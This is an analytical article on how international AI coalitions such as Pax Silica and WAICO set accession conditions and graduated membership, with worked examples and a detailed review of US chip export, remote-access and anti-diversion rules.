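# Accession conditions and graduated membership in international AI coalitions

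## AI coalitions and the terms on which states join them

An international AI coalition is a group of states that cooperate on advanced AI models, on the chips, minerals and energy those models depend on, or on testing the models for danger. Each coalition must decide which states to admit, what to ask of them and what to give them in return. Accession conditions are what a state must do or promise before a coalition admits it. Graduated membership has levels, each with its own duties and benefits, so a state can belong without taking on every duty or receiving every benefit.

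Most international AI coalitions are new. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), initiated by China, followed in Shanghai in July 2026. A looser network of government AI testing institutes dates from 2024. The US government also decides case by case which foreign buyers may get the most powerful American chips.

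### Clubs and the benefits they can withhold

Economists call a group a "club" if its members share a benefit that they can keep from outsiders. The usual small-scale example is a fenced swimming pool with a membership fee. Clean air is the opposite, since a country's people breathe it whether or not their country helped pay for it.

Conditionality means giving or withholding a benefit according to whether a state meets stated conditions. It works only where coalition members control something that the candidate wants and cannot easily find elsewhere. If outsiders get the benefit anyway, a government has little reason to accept a duty in exchange, and the coalition can only request that it meet the conditions.

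AI offers several benefits of this kind, though some are much easier to withhold than others. Advanced chips are the easiest, because they are expensive, countable physical goods that come from very few sellers. Access to frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) is the next easiest. A developer that runs a model in its own data centres and sells access over the internet can refuse customers from a given country, or close their accounts later. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run the model. Every capable open-weight model, whatever its country of origin, therefore lowers the value of model access as a reward.

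Joint investment is easy to withhold because investors choose their projects, but getting the money to flow is harder. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which Bean wrote for the think tank ORF America after a June 2026 summit, describes a Pax Silica fund that would combine proposed investment from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala. Bean found that the coalition had produced few tangible outcomes by then, and warned that its aims would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits.

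A government institute that examines a model before release can share its findings with partner institutes in confidence, but institutes often want everyone to use their testing methods. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reports that its AI centre, CAISI, released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations for public comment, so even a government that belongs to no coalition can read them for free.

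### Why a few states can withhold chips

Only a few states can withhold advanced chips, because only a few firms can make them. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes the supply chain. US companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate chip design, using specialised software from firms such as Synopsys and Siemens. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea supply the memory. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japan leads in ultra-pure materials. Elcano counts more than 50 points in the chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. A government that wants a large AI data centre therefore has to deal, directly or through a cloud company, with a few suppliers whose own governments can forbid the sale.

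The United States has the longest reach of these governments. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, it also claims control over certain goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology. Elcano describes how ASML had to halt exports of advanced equipment to China, and how South Korean firms restricted memory sales and the upgrading of their Chinese plants after direct US pressure. Advanced chips still reached China, according to Elcano, through smuggling via the United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and other territories, and Chinese-financed data centres in Malaysia and Singapore gave Chinese users computing power without any chip entering China. A coalition that offers chips as a reward has to worry about both routes, because a member could pass the benefit on to states the coalition means to exclude.

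Governments routinely control exports through licences. An export licence allows a seller to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer, usually for a stated use and often with limits on who may use the item and where it may go next. The seller applies, and officials grant the licence, refuse it or grant it with conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles applications. Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on the chip's power, the destination country and the buyer. The buyer's government may lobby for the sale or give assurances about it, but the licence goes to a company.

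### The arrangements in being in December 2026

Pax Silica began with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF. The coalition covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. For a would-be member, the most important sentence in it says that the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and chips to models and applications. The declaration does not define who counts as a trusted partner. Bean calls the design hub-and-spoke because everyone signs the same declaration and the United States then makes separate bilateral agreements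 with individual partners. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that a smaller group of ten, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further text on protecting sensitive technology, the San Francisco Declaration, in November 2026.

WAICO takes the more conventional form of an independent intergovernmental organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries founded it by signing an agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed two weeks later, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organisation's aims include wider access to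 AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). China's public pledges towards this aim have so far been modest. At the conference where WAICO was founded, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

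The institutes' network is older and more technical. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator. AISI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members, which do not include China, compare methods for testing AI systems.

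US chip export licensing controls access to the chips that most candidates for AI coalitions want, so licence terms can function much like a coalition's entry conditions. The licensing system is not itself a coalition, because one government runs it and other states do not join. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new chip rule in November 2026.

### Signing, being admitted and receiving a licence

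Officials and reporters often confuse signing a declaration, being admitted to a body that imposes duties on its members, and receiving a licence, though each has different consequences.

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that "India joins Pax Silica", and Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) used similar words, but India had only signed a statement of intentions. The Declaration has no admission procedure, voting rule, timetable or penalty, and its main verbs are "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". The signatories mention cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, which leaves each government with the policies it already had. Signing is a political signal that may damage a country's relations with Beijing,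 but it creates no duty that another signatory could enforce. The later San Francisco text goes somewhat further by setting up five working groups, though Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

Pax Silica has no formal act of admission, so its size depends on who is counted as a member. ITIF counts 25 signatories as of August, while Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two counts probably agree if Taiwan is excluded. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the EU signed, but Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement and is not a formal signatory, according to the Italian outlet Startmag. By August, 35 countries had signed a different document under the same initiative, the AI Opportunity Statement, which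 MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. At least ten of those countries had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so a headline about a state "signing on to Pax Silica" may refer to either document.

Admission to a body with a founding treaty is different, because the state normally takes on obligations, gains a say in decisions and can lose its standing if it breaks the rules. In most such bodies, the existing members must also agree to admit it. WAICO is closer to this model, although its founders joined by signing, when there were no existing members to approve them. Many treaties bind a signatory only after ratification, which is approval by its parliament or another domestic authority. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular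 Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026), the spokesperson said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying the agreement, which implies that most of the others had not yet ratified it.

The United States can license chip exports to a country that has joined none of its coalitions. In December 2025, the month in which the first seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration, it authorised exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip it had until then withheld from China, to approved Chinese customers. China belongs to no US-led chip coalition and is the main rival that Pax Silica's founders have in mind. The Declaration does not mention licences or entitle its signatories to chips. Elcano reads the H200 decision as part of a strategy of selling chips that a newer generation has already overtaken, so that the revenue pays for the next generation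 and China stays some months behind.

Permission to export also does not guarantee delivery. At the November press conference in Beijing, a journalist cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was withholding approval for large-scale imports. The spokesperson did not confirm it. If the report is right, a supplier's leverage can fail even when buyers want the goods, because the buyers' own government prefers that they buy something else.

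### Hedging states and their alternatives

Many governments would prefer not to choose between the United States and China. A hedging state maintains working ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. It might buy American chips for one data centre and Chinese equipment for another, or sign both sides' declarations, as Kazakhstan did within a month in the summer of 2026.

How far such a state will go to meet a coalition's conditions depends on its outside option, meaning what it can get without joining. For AI, that is either American products bought on the ordinary market or Chinese supply. Elcano expects countries outside Pax Silica to keep buying US chips, servers and models under conditions that Washington sets, though members would come first in a shortage. It assumes that non-aligned countries will end up buying Chinese hardware and adapting their systems to it, which would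 make a later switch more expensive. It also argues that a country can keep an equal distance from both powers only as long as this does not endanger the security of critical supply chains, and that Washington largely decides when it does.

Designers of an AI coalition will find it hard to judge whether conditional membership attracts states that deal with both the United States and China or drives them away. Strict terms protect the technology and make membership more valuable to those inside, but they also make joining more burdensome for governments that have other options. Loose terms bring in more signatures, possibly from states that intend to change very little.

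The decisions come in a rough order. Founders first have to know what their entry terms are for, because a condition meant to stop chips from leaking differs from one meant to test a candidate's loyalty. Then they write the terms on chip security and safety testing, and choose between setting fixed criteria and bargaining with each applicant, as the World Trade Organization does. They also need a rule on who decides. The informal groups of exporting states that control nuclear and missile technology have long experience with letting any one member block a candidate. Next, founders have to manage candidates, some of which may wait for years. The European Union has struggled to keep its promise of membership believable over such periods, and NATO has had to work out what to offer countries that have not yet joined. Founders can ease some of these pressures by dividing membership into levels.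 Finally, they have to make states keep their commitments after entry, when the coalition has already given them much of what it had to offer.

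## What entry terms are for and how a state weighs them

Founders attach conditions to entry mainly to screen out unreliable states, change a state's conduct before it joins, extract payment, or protect what the members share. One condition can serve several of these purposes, but each favours a different design, and a condition that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

### Four purposes

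Existing members cannot observe whether a candidate intends to keep its promises, so they look for a condition that only a state with good intentions would accept. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, describe demanding membership rules as a costly signal. A state that values the group's aims will accept the burden, while one that hopes to free ride will find it too heavy to justify joining a group whose rules it means to break. Members learn nothing from a condition that any state could easily accept. The Pax Silica Declaration sets such a condition because it has no enforceable duties. If a signatory loses goodwill in Beijing, the other members learn about its politics, but little about whether its customs officers can stop a smuggler.

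A condition meant to screen out unreliable states succeeds when such a state decides not to apply. If the condition is meant to change conduct, the same decision is a failure, because the coalition wanted that state inside and reformed. Conditions meant for reform therefore have to be within the candidate's reach and specific enough to act on, and the coalition should withhold the reward until the candidate has met them. The two purposes conflict over phase-in periods. The World Trade Organization (WTO), as Koremenos and colleagues note, requires candidates to bring key domestic economic rules into line with its own, sometimes with extra time to adjust. Extra time helps a willing state with a weak administration, but it also weakens the condition as a screen, because a state that does not intend to adjust can collect the benefits first.

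Payment can be money, minerals, energy or a promise to invest. A coalition seeking payment wants each newcomer to give as much as membership is worth to that newcomer, and this amount differs between states. Suppose one candidate would pay up to 30 to join and another up to 10. A uniform fee of 10 raises 20, and a uniform fee of 30 raises 30 but loses the second candidate. Separate bargains could raise 40. Thompson and Verdier describe the general problem in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A multilateral agreement wastes incentives because it offers all states the same terms whatever their compliance costs. Tailored bilateral agreements reduce this waste but multiply negotiating costs.

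Entry terms meant to protect shared assets leave much less room for tailoring. If members share controlled chips, model weights or confidential test results, one careless member can expose what belongs to all of them, so every member has to meet the same minimum for as long as it has access. A sacrifice made at entry, such as a public break with a rival power, might screen applicants well yet do nothing to stop a leak two years later.

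Koremenos and colleagues expect groups to restrict membership more tightly as the temptation to cheat grows. One reason, taken from earlier work by George Downs and David Rocke, is that two states may have no way to punish a third for breaking a treaty except by suspending cooperation with each other. An AI coalition has less of this problem with chips, because suppliers can cut off one buyer and keep serving the rest. But the coalition cannot recall model weights or designs that have already leaked, so a state has to meet protective conditions before it gets access.

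### Starting small or starting with everyone

Whether all members must meet the same terms also affects how many states a coalition can admit without weakening its rules. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) studies the standards that groups set for admission, and the order and speed in which they admit candidates. It argues that groups that start small tend to cooperate more deeply than those that start large, meaning that their members change their policies more.

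Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), explains the founders' reasoning with eleven states along a line. State 1 wants the strictest policy, say the least pollution of a shared sea, and state 11 wants the loosest. The members vote on one policy that binds them all. Under majority voting, the median member's preferred policy wins, since any stricter or looser proposal loses to it. The median is state 6 if all eleven join at the start, but state 3 if only states 1 to 5 do, which makes the policy much stricter. The founders can then admit the other states one at a time, as each becomes willing to accept strict limits.

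A voting rule that requires more than a simple majority helps the founders keep the strict policy as the group grows. Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds rule. Suppose the five founders have adopted state 3's preferred policy and changing it takes two-thirds of the votes. States 1, 2 and 3 oppose any loosening. When state 6 joins, three of the six members want a looser policy, but they need four votes. With eight members, five want to loosen it, but they need six. They have enough votes only when a ninth state joins. The order of entry matters as much as the pace. If less committed states were among the founders, the first policy would be looser, and the two-thirds rule would protect that policy instead.

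A group that starts small gets stricter policies from its members but, as Gilligan points out, no cooperation from the states it leaves outside. An AI coalition that keeps candidates waiting also gives them time to build on a rival's hardware.

Gilligan argues that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. For example, three states might share a polluted sea, with two keen to clean it up and one reluctant. If the keen states have agreed on low limits for themselves, admitting the third gives them no reason to pollute more. The reluctant state wants a generous limit for itself but gains nothing if its neighbours pollute more. A treaty that sets low limits for the keen states and a higher one for the third, still below what it discharges now, leaves all three better off.

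In the formal version, one state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate limit for each. Every invited state must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing and waiting for another proposal, and at least as well by complying as by cheating and taking the punishment. The proposer offers each state just enough to meet both conditions and keeps the rest of the gain.

Gilligan illustrates this with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four cuts their combined emissions to about 1.47, and the fifth still emits 2. If the fifth joins, it cuts only to 1.34, but the combined emissions of the other four fall to about 0.84, and the total for all five drops from 3.47 to 2.18. The limit for the member that proposes the treaty rises slightly, from 0.465 to 0.514. The other three original members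 accept much tougher limits, 0.11 each instead of 0.333, because the fifth state's reduction is worth it to them.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, fits this account. It began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the market economies of the time. Its early members included India, then one of the most protectionist states in the world. Members kept different tariffs, so a protectionist entrant did not force the others to raise theirs. Gilligan contrasts this with European monetary union, where countries that share a currency also share one money supply. Governments there discussed letting a "hard core" go ahead while others waited, and they set strict conditions on deficits and inflation for entry.

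Two features of the model limit its use for AI. First, Gilligan assumed that a treaty fails if any invited state rejects it, so an invited state cannot stay out and still benefit. Without this assumption, the fifth state in the numerical example would be slightly better off outside a treaty among the other four. Second, the benefits in the model reach every state, including non-members. Gilligan expected the result to carry over to benefits that only members receive, such as chips, but did not model them.

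Whether an AI coalition should begin with the most committed states or admit many at once probably depends on the condition. Members can put different sums into an investment fund or do different amounts of testing work, and a reluctant state does the others little harm. A security minimum for shared technology is closer to the single currency, because the member with the weakest controls determines how safe the technology is. Beginning with the most committed states makes sense there. The founders of Pax Silica have so far put broad membership first in their common text, though Washington can still ask for more in its bilateral agreements.

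Later research has complicated the choice between few members and many. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups face the trade-off when they negotiate a first agreement, because their members' preferences differ more, but expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several dimensions, so a single scale from shallow to deep is probably misleading. A coalition could, for instance, write specific rules on reporting test results but vague ones on chips. In the climate model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition that starts small can grow large over time, and the choice is between lasting agreements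 that are narrow and deep and short-lived ones that are broad and shallow.

### How a candidate weighs an offer

A candidate has to decide whether the offer as a whole is worth taking, whatever purposes the founders had in mind. The following condition is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state joins if

pB − C − L > outside option

B is the benefit of membership, and p is the chance that the coalition delivers the benefit and does not later withdraw it. C is the burden of compliance, and L is the damage to ties with the rival power.

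Suppose B is 100, C is 20, L is 30 and the outside option is zero. If p is 0.8, the expected benefit is 80 and the state gains 30 by joining. If p is 0.5, the expected benefit is 50, which equals C plus L, so the state gains nothing. The conditions and the promised reward are the same in both cases, but the candidate trusts the coalition less in the second. Because the state bears C and L whether or not the benefit arrives, doubt about delivery lowers its gain by as much as it lowers the expected benefit. To restore a gain of 30 at p = 0.5, the coalition would have to raise the benefit from 100 to 160, and it could well be easier to make the promise more believable.

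The gain of 30 is also the most the coalition can charge for entry. If stricter security rules raise the cost of compliance by 20, only 10 remains for fees or investment pledges. Founders who draft each condition separately can easily overlook this limit and make demands that are each reasonable but that no candidate will accept together.

Governments do not add up their interests in this way. Exporters may bear the loss in L while cloud companies benefit, and the exporters may have more influence with the government. Koremenos and colleagues also assume that states are risk-averse. A risk-averse government would want a wide margin before it accepted definite costs for an uncertain reward, so even p = 0.6, with an expected gain of 10, might not persuade it.

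### Exclusivity conditions and rival offers

An exclusivity condition bars members from joining a rival coalition. Suppose the rival offers a hedging state a membership worth 25 after costs, and p is still 0.8. If the state may join both, it gets 55 from the two memberships and 25 from the rival alone, so joining the first coalition still adds 30. Under an exclusivity condition, the state has to choose between them, and the 25 becomes its outside option.

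| Rival's offer | Exclusivity condition | Value of joining the first coalition | Value of staying out of it | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | No | 55 | 25 | Joins both |
| 25 | Yes | 30 | 25 | Joins the first coalition only |
| 40 | No | 70 | 40 | Joins both |
| 40 | Yes | 30 | 40 | Joins the rival only |

When the rival raises its offer from 25 to 40, the first coalition loses the state only if it has insisted on exclusivity. The condition therefore starts a bidding contest the coalition could have avoided. It also raises the level of trust the coalition needs. With exclusivity, the state breaks even at p = 0.75 if the rival offers 25 and at 0.9 if the rival offers 40, compared with 0.5 without exclusivity.

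A rival government can also threaten to cut trade or investment, which raises L. If L rises from 30 to 60, the gain at p = 0.8 disappears, even if the coalition lets members join both sides.

Founders may still want exclusivity, because a member of two coalitions might pass technology from one to the other, and because giving up a rival membership is a sacrifice that signals allegiance. But allegiance is a poor guide to whether a state can keep chips secure. Exclusivity is hard to accept for a state with close Chinese trade ties and excellent customs controls, and easy for one with few Chinese ties and poor controls. If the founders mainly fear leaks, the condition may turn away the safer of the two. A narrower rule, such as one that keeps the rival's equipment out of the data centres where the controlled chips run, would be easier to accept for a state that wants ties with both sides, and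 would address leaks more directly. Kazakhstan signed both sides' texts, so it evidently did not have to choose.

### When a screening condition works

Suppose two candidates look alike from outside. The reliable one would keep controlled computing power away from barred users, while the unreliable one already earns money by renting computing power to them. The coalition requires both to open their large data centres to inspection. This would cost the reliable state 20, for staff and paperwork, and the unreliable state 90, because inspections would end its rental business. For both, B is 100, p is 0.8, L is 30 and the outside option is zero. The reliable state gains 30 by joining, so it joins. The unreliable state would lose 40, so it stays out. The inspection requirement thus separates the two without any official having to judge either government's intentions.

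A flat entry fee of 20 in place of the inspections would not have separated the two states, because both would have paid it and gained 30. The inspections do separate them because they cost the unreliable state much more than the other.

Koremenos and colleagues see this kind of sorting in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since states unwilling to accept its rules have generally refused to sign instead of signing and cheating. Iraq, Libya and North Korea are serious exceptions, as all three joined the treaty and pursued weapons in secret. A state that expects to deceive inspectors weighs only the burden of appearing to comply when it decides whether to join.

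Screening also fails if the benefit is large enough. If B rises to 200 and everything else stays the same, the expected benefit is 160. The reliable state then gains 110 and the unreliable state gains 40, even after giving up its rental business, so both join. With these costs, the inspections separate the two states only while the expected benefit is between 50 and 120. Neither state joins below that range, and both join above it. A coalition that offers the most advanced chips therefore needs harder conditions than one that offers training places.

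The coalition could add a fee of 50 to the inspections. The unreliable state would then lose 10 by joining, while the reliable state would still gain 60. The fee fails if the unreliable state values membership more, perhaps because it hopes to resell some of the new chips without the inspectors noticing. If membership is worth 300 to it instead of 200, it gains 120 before the fee, against 110 for the reliable state. Any fee high enough to keep it out would also keep out the reliable state.

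Founders who cannot keep the unreliable state out might still be able to change its conduct. If the inspections continue and end the rental business, the larger reward has led the state to reform. But if the state expects the inspections to lapse after a year or two, it can join, close the business until they stop, and then reopen it with better chips.

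## Chip security, customer screening and non-diversion terms

A non-diversion assurance is a promise by a government or company that controlled chips will not reach barred users, whether by resale or by rental over the internet. A dishonest buyer can make the same promise as an honest one, so a coalition needs terms that assign specific duties to one party and let another check that they are carried out.

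The most detailed terms of this kind are in a US regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The US imposed it unilaterally, but a coalition could adopt most of its provisions, and countries with large data centres already have to deal with them.

### The US rule of November 2026

Before this rule, US export controls restricted buying advanced chips but not renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this difference to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, a position it confirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a top Nvidia chip could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

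Congress had tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US think tank, supports the aim but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud services too narrow. The November rule instead attaches the condition to the chips, which BIS already controls, and leaves the rental service largely alone.

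Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced AI chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so sellers can't avoid the licence requirement by choosing not to ask. BIS decides applications case by case. Recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, are exempt.

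The text calls the controlled chips "Super Intelligence (SI)" semiconductors, but they are ordinary AI chips. Following an executive order, US documents now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power used in US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and roughly 760 chips reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 333 chips are enough. They would fill fewer than five of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia sells. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026),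 in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

Only computing power supplied to companies from the listed countries counts towards the threshold. An operator with 50,000 chips could rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers without crossing it. Spreading the chips over several "linked data centres" does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds up their computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If two sites each rent 400 H100s to Chinese firms, each supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit, but if the sites are linked, they supply about 12.6 million and need a licence.

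The linking provision may not cover a customer that spreads its orders among unrelated operators. Ten operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese firm, or 7,000 in all, without any of them crossing the threshold. The firm would struggle to train a large model on chips divided this way, because training requires them to exchange data constantly over fast connections, but it could much more easily split up the work of running a finished model for users.

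The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so some operators may also worry about their rentals from before November.

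A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to this country-based requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents computing power to Chinese firms above the threshold still needs a licence.

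Governments as well as companies can face penalties under the rule. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require more chip licences or move them to a less favourable group in the US export control system. These groups determine which goods need a licence, so a downgrade could affect trade far beyond AI. Because the rule does not define toleration, a government could find it hard to tell whether it has done enough. A coalition that copied this term would do better to list the failures that count as toleration.

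### Finding out who the customer is

In customer screening, chip sellers and data centres check who owns, controls and uses the computing power they supply. An operator must identify the company that signs the contract, trace its owners up to the ultimate parent, find where that parent is headquartered, and add up the computing power the operator supplies to all customers from the listed countries. It must repeat these checks when a customer changes owners. All data centres in Singapore will need to audit their clients' direct and indirect ownership, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Officials can check compliance by asking for the operator's records. Wise expected the House bill to require similar work from cloud companies, including documents for individual transactions.

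A Chinese firm can evade these checks by using a shell company whose registered owner is a friendly local businessman, or by renting from a middleman. The rule covers indirect access, so renting through a middleman is still a violation, but the operator normally sees only the company that pays it. A parent company could also get around the headquarters test by moving its head office to a country that is not on the list. A coalition could screen customers better than a single supplier because its members could search their company registers and tax records for one another.

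Chip factories also have to screen customers, because a firm that cannot buy Nvidia chips might design its own and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip manufacturers and for the companies that package chips. The November rule gives them fewer ways to clear an order from a designer in a country that now faces a licence requirement. If a coalition restricted only finished chips and did not require such checks, wealthy buyers could still get chips by having their own designs made.

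### Stopping resale

Matching export controls require each member government to list AI chips as controlled goods under its own law and to require permits for exporting them. American law already forbids unlicensed shipment of the chips from Malaysia to China, but American customs officers do not work in Malaysian ports. Malaysian officers can stop a shipment if Malaysian law contains the same ban. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia and other AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, though it promised to help other governments monitor trade in them (Fortune, 2025). A month later Malaysia began to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips.

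The United States has rewarded governments that match its export controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted controls in line with US policy. A coalition can confirm that a member has put such controls into law by reading the law, but must check seizures and prosecutions to see whether officials enforce them.

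Smugglers evade matching controls by labelling goods falsely or sending them through a country that has no such law. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or roughly $270,000 each, about the price of one eight-chip server. Customs officers could easily miss consignments of that size. Of the three transit countries, only Malaysia is among the five that now need a licence, and India has signed both Pax Silica texts.

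An end-user assurance is a signed statement by the buyer about who will use the chips, where and for what. Governments can also give assurances, as the United Arab Emirates has done. A buyer can evade the term by lying, and the seller may never find out unless someone visits the site. A signed statement is still useful because it can turn a breach of a foreign export rule into an offence under local law. According to Garekar, Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. IntelliNews' *Singapore’s chip fraud scandal has global repercussions* reports that, in an earlier case, a Singapore court set bail for three men after the authorities seized servers that a minister said probably contained US-controlled chips.

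Re-export consent requires the holder to ask the supplier's government for permission before selling or moving the chips. The November rule extends this duty to changes in how a data centre uses them. It also removes a common exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so a controlled chip stays under US control even when it is built into a foreign server. A coalition that writes its own consent term should cover the sale of the company that owns the chips, since such a sale can transfer control of the chips without moving them. Consent rules make a secret transfer illegal, but the coalition needs other terms to detect it.

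### Keeping track of the chips

Security standards for data centres cover building security, staff vetting, network access and logging, and auditors can test most of these measures on site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) shows how a coalition could reward operators for meeting such standards. BIS vets a data centre in advance and then lets it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The tiered US rule of January 2025 added baseline security obligations for approved centres, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) dates to January 2026, but the government dropped the rule before enforcing it. The standards protect chips and model weights from thieves and hackers but do little against a complicit operator.

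With a chip registry, the coalition would record each controlled chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale, move or breakdown. Licence applications and the monthly reports on exempt American firms already give BIS part of this information around the time of sale, but a registry would also track the chips afterwards. Its reliability would depend on inspections, because an owner could keep listing chips it no longer has.

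A registry makes inspections take much less work. Suppose an operator has registered 10,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. An inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 30 are present is about 0.9 to the power of 30, or 4%, so the inspector has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are missing, the inspector has to check about 300 to reach 95%. Without serial numbers, an operator could pass by borrowing chips from another site for the day.

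Inspectors need permission from the country they visit, so a coalition should make that permission a condition of joining. The coalition also has to prevent advance warning of inspections and give inspectors access to customer records, because even a full count of the chips would not show whether a Chinese company was renting them.

Location verification would let officials check where chips are without travelling. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is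 only weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because a congested network can also cause a delay.

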